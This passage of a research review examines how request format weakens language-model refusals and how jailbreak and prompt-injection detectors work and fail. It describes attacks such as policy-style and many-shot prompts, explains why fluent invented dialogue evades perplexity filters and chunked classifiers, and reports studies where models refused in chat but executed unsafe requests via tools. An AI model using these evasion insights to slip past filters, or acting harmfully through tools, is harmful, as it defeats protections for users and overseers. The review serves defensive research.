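Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that did most to promote the answer letters in Llama. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. So choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, though switching off these heads restored only a little of the refusal. A single letter also reveals much less than a written explanation, so some of the difference in refusals between the two formats may be reasonable.

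The effect can be much smaller in other tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 matched items on five models. On the social-bias items, the models gave safe answers 94.3% of the time in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

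Agents are a more worrying case because a tool call is itself a structured format. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they would refuse unsafe requests in chat but carry them out through a tool, in some cases for 66% of the requests the model had refused. The internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool use in four of the models. But restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so the weaker signal is only part of the cause. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also reports that models refuse in chat but act through tools, and cites an earlier study in which attacks through function calls, the format for using tools, succeeded more than 90% of the time on older models.

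Two other studies changed the form of the request. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) adapted four models to text rewritten by rules that preserve its meaning. Their scores on ordinary tasks changed by at most four percentage points, but the rate at which they failed to refuse harmful requests rose substantially. *StructTransform* (2025) found that safety training focused on JSON carried over poorly to SQL, a database language. We would expect both results if a model's abilities transfer to a new format more easily than its refusals do.

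The closest comparison of layouts is HiddenLayer's *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which shares two authors with the company's Policy Puppetry post and tests which instruction a model follows when two conflict. The benchmark planted instructions in the output of tools, either as plain text or with formatting that made them seem to stand outside the surrounding data. Across 32 model configurations, the models resisted the plain version 75.4% of the time and the formatted version 69.6%. Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted both versions every time, while xAI's Grok 4.20 resisted the formatted version more often than the plain one (60.6% against 50.6%). Nearly all the planted instructions were harmless in themselves, so the test measures whether models obey the wrong source, not whether they stop refusing harmful requests.

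None of these experiments compares the same harmful request in prose and in a policy file with everything else unchanged, so none isolates the effect of the layout. Together they favour the second explanation, because lists, answer letters and rewritten text weakened refusals without claiming any authority. The third explanation has direct evidence, but only for claims to be the user. The first remains largely untested. I would guess that a policy-style layout has a modest effect on most current models and that much of Policy Puppetry's reported success came from its other ingredients.

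### How instruction-hierarchy training is meant to help

Under the instruction hierarchy, a text's rank depends on the role it arrives in and not on its appearance. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, express the rule in terms of sets of acceptable answers. Start with all possible answers and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that role i's instructions allow, then the set still open after role i is

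Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Suppose a shop's system message restricts its chatbot to orders and returns. If a customer asks for a short answer about a return, the chatbot should comply, because the request only narrows the set of responses the system message allows. If a customer pastes in a policy file that requires tax advice, the chatbot should ignore the file, however it is laid out, because no response could satisfy both the file and the system message.

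*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that first proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, notes that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. If the system message doesn't mention weapons, a policy file asking for help with a weapon doesn't contradict it, and the only obstacle is refusal training. The hierarchy can help directly only if the developer writes a safety policy into the system message.

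Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. But according to the paper's appendix, they placed those jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. Respect for rank therefore can't explain that improvement, and the model may simply have become more likely to treat prompts as attacks. It also refused more harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and a year later HiddenLayer presented Policy Puppetry as the first bypass since this training that worked on almost all leading models.

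Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a harder version of the training. A second model searched for lower-ranking messages that would make GPT-5 Mini break a higher-ranking rule, and a short program checked each answer. The rules were simple, such as never revealing a PIN, so that the model could fail only by obeying the wrong instruction. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Before | After |
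|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user messages | 84% | 95% |
| System against developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's own test of planted instructions | 44% | 100% |
| Public test of planted instructions | 88% | 91% |
| Chats in which it beat the older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

One set of attacks held back for testing used fake system messages to give the attacker authority, much like a policy-style prompt. The training improved robustness to these too. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, though the training had included no jailbreaks.

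The more demanding test used 127 paid people who could revise their attacks after each failure. They got the model to break the rule in 36.2% of tasks before its training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, up from 33). Adding a second check on the model's answers lowered the rate to 7.1%. An attacking model trained against the new version became steadily more successful.

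IH-Benchmark shows that protection is uneven across companies. On average, models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, and the user's instructions over a conflicting tool output 69.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best overall, with 98.3% and 97.2%, while the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. Developers can improve some of these figures by adding wording to the system message, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Such additions raised average resistance to direct requests to break the system message's rules from 78.3% to 93.2%.

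GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all of the planted instructions in IH-Benchmark, but the forged user turns that Edelman and colleagues built from everyday tasks fooled it every time. A high score on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model identifies an instruction's rank by its role.

Training models to ignore every claim of authority in ordinary text would also rule out some legitimate designs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes labelling each instruction in a message with a privilege level, with a rule at the start stating which level takes priority. This would let an agent handle many more sources than the usual four or five roles allow. Because the labels are ordinary text, though, an application using them would have to remove imitations from user input and tool output.

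## What formal features do detectors look for?

An application must find imitation markers or policy files in incoming text before it can strip them out. The simplest detectors compute numbers that describe the form of a text and flag the text if any of those numbers passes a threshold.

| Feature | Attack it suits | What the detector has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Many-shot prompts, long filler | A token count |
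| Speaker markers or question-and-answer pairs in one message | Many-shot prompts written out as text | A pattern search |
| Repetition and regularity | Many-shot prompts that reuse one layout | Word counts or a compression program |
| Density of tags, brackets and labelled fields | Policy-style prompts | A character count |
| Strings that imitate special tokens | Role spoofing | A search for listed strings |
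| Unusual spelling or encoding | Disguised requests | A tokenizer |
| Perplexity | Machine-made gibberish | A language model |

The compute a detector needs matters because it has to read every prompt, including the harmless ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of more than 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases because they judged perplexity and trained classifiers too compute-intensive at that scale.

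### Length, repeated turns and regularity

Providers already count the tokens in each prompt because they charge by the token, so measuring length takes no extra work. Length is a useful signal for detecting the original many-shot attack, but a poor one on its own, because some effective attack prompts are no longer than an ordinary pasted report.

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a guide to its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a rule that flags long prompts whose text is easy to predict. The software divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. For fluent text, the rule is close to a length limit. Text with a perplexity of 12 is flagged once its length exceeds about 1,080 (89.79 × 12), which is under three pages even if the software counts in tokens. The rule caught 31.19% of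 the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's collection and flagged 7.44% of the harmless prompts. NVIDIA had set the threshold at the average score of those same jailbreaks, so both rates could differ on other prompts.

A more direct test for a many-shot prompt is to count the invented exchanges. *Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a given form, to find question-and-answer pairs by their punctuation, and sets a flag if there are three or more. The lower the threshold, the more attacks it caught and the more harmless prompts it flagged.

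A threshold of three examples is far below what the classic attack needs. A developer could raise it to 20 and still catch a 128-shot prompt, but would miss the newer attacks that need only about ten examples.

The flag was one of ten that supplemented a trained language model in the detector. Eight were for telltale words and two for sentence structure. Adding the two structural flags raised the share of attacks caught from 95.6% to 98.6% on the team's own test set and from 79.2% to 84.3% on an outside one. On the team's own set, the share of detections that were real attacks fell slightly, from 98.8% to 98.0%. Ji and colleagues added both structural flags at once, so we can't tell how much the pair count contributed.

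A pair count covers only the text inside one message, so it misses dialogues that a caller sends as separate turns. The service could count turns instead, but legitimate conversations can also have many turns.

Regularity is a third clue, because an attacker who generates hundreds of dialogues with one program tends to give them all the same layout. In the prompts that Chen and colleagues used to test their defence, every harmful question began with the same three words and every harmful answer was a bulleted list. A detector could measure this regularity with little computation by counting lines that begin alike, or by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more.

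*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source detector that looks for changes in style. It computes nine features for each stretch of 50 tokens, including the density of punctuation, the proportion of capital letters and the proportion of the vocabulary that occurs only once. A change in style can indicate a change of author, as when someone plants an instruction in another person's email. A block of policy-style text in a chatty email should cause a jump in punctuation density. But a many-shot prompt has much the same style from its first dialogue to its last, so the detector would probably miss it.

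### Tags, forged markers and odd spelling

A policy-style prompt has many more brackets, colons and field names per line than a typical message. A detector can count them in one pass through the text, but the count can't be used to tell an attacker's file from a programmer's. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, therefore scored structure by its purpose. Their score has components for attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, imitations of a system prompt, redefinitions of the model's role and signs of evasion.

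Adding this score to other detectors improved them modestly in some settings, and it helped in harder cases where the detector had to keep false alarms low. Trained language models did best overall, but no detector was best in every setting, and a simpler detector based on word use stayed competitive on a benchmark with difficult harmless prompts.

Layout reveals only some jailbreaks. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt attacks, reviews an older list of ten jailbreak patterns. One is a prompt written as a program, which has a visible layout. The list also includes personas, claimed research purposes and appeals to the model's duty to help, which depend on wording.

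A detector can catch role spoofing by searching for the strings that stand for special tokens in well-known templates. This can also catch forged markers that never become reserved tokens, but it finds only the strings on its list.

Exact matching is also fragile, because changing a string's spacing or encoding prevents a match. The rule engine in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) therefore first converts variant characters to a standard form, collapses extra spaces and decodes common encodings such as Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. It then applies patterns that cover attempts to override instructions, change the model's role or extract the system prompt.

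Disguised spelling usually takes more tokens than ordinary spelling. A tokenizer gives a string its own token only if the string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, so ordinary words become one or two tokens each, while enciphered text breaks into many short fragments. *Broken-Token* (2025) filters prompts by the number of characters per token. If 2,000 characters of English make 500 tokens, the ratio is 4. If the same passage makes 1,000 tokens after encoding, the ratio falls to 2. The filter needs no language model and no knowledge of the cipher. It might catch the disguised spelling in the Policy Puppetry template, but a few altered words in a long prompt would barely change the ratio.

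### Perplexity and the dilution problem

To compute perplexity, a language model reads a text from left to right and assigns each token xᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A token with a probability of about 8% contributes 2.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 contributes 10. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

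Suppose a prompt has 2,000 ordinary tokens at 2.5 nats each. Its perplexity is e^2.5, or 12.2. An attacker now adds 20 strange tokens at 10 nats each. The average rises to

(2,000 × 2.5 + 20 × 10) / 2,020 = 2.574

and the perplexity to 13.1. Ordinary prompts differ from each other by far more than that, so no useful threshold separates the two.

Many filters therefore cut the text into short windows and score it by the window with the highest perplexity. With windows of 10 tokens, a run of 20 strange tokens always fills at least one window, and that window has a perplexity of about 22,000. *SCI-Defense* (2026) protects systems that use language models to rank products. It applies this method to the first 1,024 tokens of each text, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That may be enough for a product description, but it would cover only about three dialogues of a many-shot prompt.

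Detectors that score a prompt in windows are more likely to raise a false alarm on a long prompt, because each extra window is another chance for one. If an ordinary window crosses the threshold by chance once in 10,000 times, independently of the others, a harmless 100-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 70,000-token prompt has a 50% chance. A single window over the threshold is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack in a long prompt than in a short one.

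### The filters of 2023

The first perplexity filters were a response to GCG, whose search for effective strings usually produced gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 attack prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

Some harmless prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks, especially single words, short phrases, code, mathematics and text in other languages. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a full request plus a long string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It achieved an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best single threshold on perplexity. The F2 score combines missed attacks and false alarms, giving more weight to missed attacks.

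The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. Its overall score was high only because the test set contained so few human-written jailbreaks.

Some of the strings generated in the experiment were still the attack's starting placeholder, a row of 20 exclamation marks, and these prompts all had a perplexity below 18. This is relevant to many-shot prompts because a model quickly comes to predict a repeated token, so repetition makes a perplexity filter less likely to flag a prompt, while a detector for regularity would be more likely to flag it.

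Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared a filter that scored the whole prompt with one that scored 10-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in the public benchmark AdvBench. Both filters stopped nearly every GCG prompt but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

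The researchers then changed the attack to favour low perplexity as well. Nearly all of the new strings could pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The attack also lost most of its power as the researchers put more weight on fluency. Jain and colleagues concluded that evading such a filter was hard for the optimisers of the time. That conclusion applies only to attackers who need strange strings.

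### Why invented dialogue passes

The invented dialogues in a many-shot prompt consist of ordinary sentences, so a filter that searches them for a window of unlikely text may find nothing. The repeated layout should make later dialogues even easier to predict than the first.

Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against 32-shot prompts in 2026. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

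| Model and benchmark | No defence | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 74.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 43.5 | 39.0 |

The filter lowered the success rate by about a tenth in each row. It lowered the success of the study's three other attacks by a similar proportion, 10% to 13%, even though one of them, Crescendo, works through a gradual conversation. So the filter probably wasn't responding to the form of the many-shot prompts. It also added about 0.9 seconds to a 64-shot prompt because it needed another pass through a model.

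Perplexity detectors also did poorly on readable attacks in other tests. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports 3,000 attack records at five different thresholds, including 346 successful jailbreaks, and the detector never fired. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity thresholds worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text.

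*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) measured the overlap between attacks and harmless prompts with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For whole-prompt perplexity, the AUC was within 0.04 of 0.5 on all six models. The researchers appear to have matched the harmless prompts to the perplexity of the fluent attacks, which would partly explain this result.

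An alternative is to follow the scores token by token and raise an alarm where they shift abruptly, which also shows where the added string begins. This suits attacks in which the added text differs clearly from the text around it, but a prompt made of similar dialogues from start to finish has few abrupt shifts to detect.

The extra computation needed to measure perplexity depends on who does it. NVIDIA's software uses the large version of GPT-2. For prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, it took an average of 115 to 157 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics processor and two to three seconds on an ordinary processor. Google notes that a provider might need no extra computation, because its model can produce the required probabilities while serving the prompt. *Broken-Token* also mentions a substitute from 2025 that uses less computation by looking up the probabilities of short token sequences in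 a table. These methods make the filter faster, but they don't help it flag fluent dialogue, which still has low perplexity.

### From rules to trained classifiers

The simplest way to combine features is to write a rule for each and flag a prompt if any rule fires. NVIDIA's software pairs its length rule with one that measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. But the threshold is the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so catching 49 was guaranteed. The software also lets a request through if the detector is unavailable, so an outage silently removes the protection.

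Hand-written rules are easy to inspect, but someone has to choose every threshold. A trained classifier, such as Alon and Kamfonas's two-feature one, learns its weights from labelled examples. Ji and colleagues combined both approaches by joining the ten flags to the output of DeBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, and training a final layer to weight each.

Other detectors learn which features of the text indicate a jailbreak, without being given layout features. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers that use weighted word counts with BERT, a small language model trained further on the task. The best word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.987, and BERT 0.997.

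Hawkins and colleagues also listed the words that set jailbreaks apart, including "OpenAI", "ethics" and "guidelines", which suggests that the jailbreaks often discussed the model and its rules. An invented dialogue in which an assistant simply answers questions needn't contain any of these words.

### Prompt Guard 2

Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, one of the better-documented detectors, labels a text benign or malicious. Its documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, describes a DeBERTa-type model with 86 million parameters, and a smaller version has 22 million. The training data combined ordinary web text and prompts with public collections of attacks, synthetic injections, and attacks that had worked against earlier versions.

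Meta altered the tokenizer so that inserted spaces and broken-up words are less likely to fool the classifier. To reduce false alarms, it also added a training penalty for extreme scores on harmless prompts, which discourages the classifier from fitting those examples too closely. Meta tested the classifier on a private benchmark made from datasets not used in training.

| Version | AUC (English) | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Time per 512 tokens |
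|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a strict threshold. Prompt Guard 1, in the first row, ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly on average but missed nearly four in five attacks at such a threshold.

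Outside tests of the 86M version vary widely. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of instructions planted in outside data, while it flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. Mozilla's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports that it caught 97.3% of the attacks in one dataset, Gandalf, in which people try to extract a password. On another, from the company deepset, it had an F1 score of 0.235. (F1 balances the share of attacks caught against the share of flags that are right. If every flag was right, a score of 0.235 means that the detector caught about 13% of the attacks.)

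Meta's definition of an attack is probably part of the explanation. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful, while many datasets also include role-play and other indirect methods.

That definition leaves out the plain many-shot prompt, which contains no instruction to ignore anything. The classifier also accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. At about 340 tokens per dialogue, each piece holds one or two dialogues, so the classifier can't detect that the prompt contains hundreds. A 70,000-token prompt splits into 137 pieces, which take nearly 13 seconds to scan one after another. To catch the repetition, a developer would need to count the dialogues across the whole prompt separately.

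### What trained classifiers learn

Meta says that prompts resembling known attacks reliably get the highest scores, but doesn't say which features produce those scores. Fomin's experiments offer indirect evidence about the features that such classifiers learn. He trained linear probes on the activations of four open models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, but this fell to 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn and tested on it.

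The difference suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets each contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identified one of them also revealed the correct label. A corporate email archive, for example, contained only harmless text, so a probe could learn that email formatting means "safe". A classifier can therefore learn to detect form unintentionally, and the form it learns may result from how researchers happened to assemble the data.

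To look for such shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations into thousands of features and examined the 50 with the most weight. He called a feature a shortcut if leaving out one of the datasets cut its weight by at least half. Shortcuts made up 28% of the top features on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on how strict the definition is, so the exact share means little. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features caused the gap, and a developer can't expect to close it by deleting them.

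## How often do harmless prompts have the same form?

A detector that associates a layout with attacks will also flag people who use that layout for ordinary work. Most of the features that detectors look for have such users:

- A support team might paste 300 old complaints, each followed by its category, and ask the model to sort a new one.
- Journalists paste interview transcripts, and companies paste customer chats, with every speaker labelled.
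- Programmers paste configuration files and code, often to ask why they don't work.
- Documentation about chat templates contains the strings that stand for special tokens, and so do bug reports from people who run their own models.
- Security researchers and teachers quote jailbreaks to ask how they work.

Hand-written rules can easily match these harmless uses. Akinrele and Gowda's structural score treats a speaker label such as "assistant:" as a sign of role spoofing and gives it the second-highest weight of any single sign, but a pasted customer chat may contain the same label. To compensate, the score drops when a prompt discusses system prompts or mentions research or teaching, unless the prompt also shows signs of overriding instructions, evading filters or seeking harm. The score also drops slightly for prompts longer than 220 tokens, whether they are pasted transcripts or many-shot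 jailbreaks.

### Why 1% is too high

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8% of its flags are correct.

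In general, if b is the share of prompts that are attacks, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate f affects the share of flags that are correct far more than the detection rate t does. If f is 1%, catching all 100 attacks in a million prompts instead of 90 would raise that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, a detector that catches 90 attacks could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 11,000. The figure of 100 attacks per million is invented, but even with ten times as many attacks and f still at 1%, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

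Developers usually set a threshold by scoring a sample of harmless prompts and choosing the value that only 5% or 1% of them exceed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such thresholds hold for real users. They ran a windowed perplexity filter and four detectors that read a model's internal signals on four small open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. The perplexity filter flagged 12% to 17% of these, depending on the model. MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples, flagged 12% to 27%. Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so the rates would differ somewhat from 5% by chance, but most of the increases were too large for chance to explain.

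Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rates back to around 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, none of the four internal detectors had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any model. MTK on Llama 3 caught 17.4% of attacks, although its AUC was 0.962. The perplexity filter caught 9% to 17% on average, but on three of the models it caught every attack of one kind that adds strange strings.

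A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the share of attacks caught. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of those string attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Developers should therefore measure the false positive rate on the traffic the detector will screen.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. If a detector raises no alarms on n harmless prompts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To support a claim of 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 suitable harmless prompts with no alarms.

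### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the best-known test of over-flagging, NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. To find these words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words. The language model then wrote the prompts, a third of them with one of the remaining words, a third with two and a third with three. In one, someone asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

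Four open detectors each flagged more than 40% of these harmless prompts. Li and Liu traced the error in one detector to its attention, which fell almost entirely on the word "ignore".

These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer guard models do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%, and LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. Each group has only 113 prompts, so each rate reflects at most 12 false alarms. A detector can also get a perfect score by flagging hardly anything. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports that, on another benchmark, a small version of ShieldGemma caught only 18% of plainly harmful requests.

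Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, to avoid the mistake. They ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it flagged as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and retrained it with those prompts added. It did far better than the other open detectors on NotInject. But the added prompts trained it not to flag harmless prompts for suspicious words, and NotInject doesn't test whether a detector flags harmless prompts for suspicious layouts.

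### Harmless text in a machine's format

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on tool outputs, the text that an AI agent reads most. Liu ran the correct tool calls for two agent benchmarks without any language model or attacker, so every output was harmless. The 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 outputs in YAML, a format common in configuration files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, produced 1,533 outputs in JSON.

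The table gives AgentDojo results for four of the detectors, in per cent. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. The last column shows the share of planted instructions each detector caught with its threshold reset to a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | Tool outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
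| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 |
| PIGuard | 9.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 |

PIGuard gave the same score as InjecGuard on every input that Liu tried, so the detector that Li and Liu had trained to avoid over-flagging still flagged nearly a third of these outputs. PIGuard scored one of them, a one-line message confirming a password change, as certain to be an attack. Tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, so errors at that rate stopped most of them.

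These errors came partly from formatting. When Liu deleted the YAML field names and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate on a related set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Removing the markup from software documentation lowered the false positive rate there from 24.6% to 5.6%.

The training data may explain why. Li and Liu added 435 synthetic attack samples in 17 formats, including JSON and configuration files, because attacks in these formats were rare in their data. If harmless files in the same formats were also rare, the detector could have learned that the format indicates an attack. Neither paper tests this, but training a second version with an equal number of harmless files in those formats would be an easy check.

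Over-flagging of structured text isn't inevitable, since other detectors avoided it. Horizon-Labs, trained on inputs resembling those of agents, flagged at most 0.7% of the outputs on either benchmark and caught every planted instruction on τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure it, which slightly inflates the results for all of the detectors.

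### The same wrapper around a harmless request

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 100 harmful requests written as policy files and 100 ordinary questions written as plain sentences. A detector that flags every policy file and nothing else gets a perfect score. If the researcher also puts harmless questions into the same policy layout, the detector flags all of those too, which shows that it responds only to the layout. These harmless questions are matched controls, meaning they have the same form as the attack but make a different request.

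Waibl and colleagues put 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests through the same jailbreak techniques. Across all the harmless prompts in jailbreak form, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful.

The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged in two kinds of wrapper. One puts the request inside JSON, XML or Markdown, including policy-style layouts. The other puts a few harmless questions and answers before the request.

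| Detector | Layout, harmful | Layout, harmless | Q&A, harmful | Q&A, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 100 | 100 | 92.6 | 41 |
| PIGuard | 100 | 100 | 5.6 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 89.4 | 82 | 52.4 | 64 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52.9 | 37 | 2.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 25 | 91.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.9 | 1 | 92.3 | 0 |

Lakera Guard and PIGuard did not distinguish harmful from harmless requests at all in structured layouts, although their results on harmful requests alone look flawless. When requests followed question-and-answer pairs, LLM Guard flagged harmless ones more often than harmful ones. Each figure for harmless requests is based on 100 prompts, so it could be off by about 10 percentage points.

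The layout figures probably overstate false alarms on ordinary configuration files, because the example Waibl and colleagues print tells the model to ignore its training. They count a prompt as harmless if the request inside it is harmless, even when the text around the request contains such an instruction. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag attempts to override instructions whatever the request, so Meta would count some of these flags as correct.

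Of these tests, the question-and-answer wrapper is the most similar to a many-shot prompt, but it contains only a handful of pairs. None of these benchmarks measures false alarms on prompts with hundreds of harmless worked examples, so the false positive rate of a detector that counts dialogues is unknown for the people most likely to trigger it.

A matched control gives the false positive rate among prompts that share the attack's form. To predict the number of false alarms, a developer also needs to know how common that form is. Suppose one harmless prompt in 200 contains a configuration file, and a detector flags half of those and nothing else. Its overall false positive rate is 0.25%, or about 2,500 false alarms per million harmless prompts, and all of them affect people who work with configuration files. The studies above don't report how often users send such files, so a developer would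 need a service's own logs to make this calculation.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) used matched controls to test five methods that look for injections in a model's internal state. For each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless documents were placed in the same template, which states a trusted task and then gives the outside content. The harmless documents included an excerpt from Jordanian labour law and a request to a web service. All detection scores are AUCs and use the same 1,000 controls.

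- The overall AUC compares all 2,000 injections with the controls. The best method reached 0.836 on Qwen and a different one reached 0.935 on Gemma.
- The AUC for successful attacks uses only the injections that the model obeyed, which were 800 on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.
- The AUC for unsuccessful attacks uses only the remaining injections.

On Qwen, two methods had nearly the same overall AUC, 0.794 and 0.793. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, scored 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on unsuccessful ones. PIShield, a probe trained to recognise that an injection is present, scored 0.637 and 0.898. PIShield was worse at detecting successful attacks than unsuccessful ones, perhaps because a model that notices an obvious injection is also more likely to resist it.

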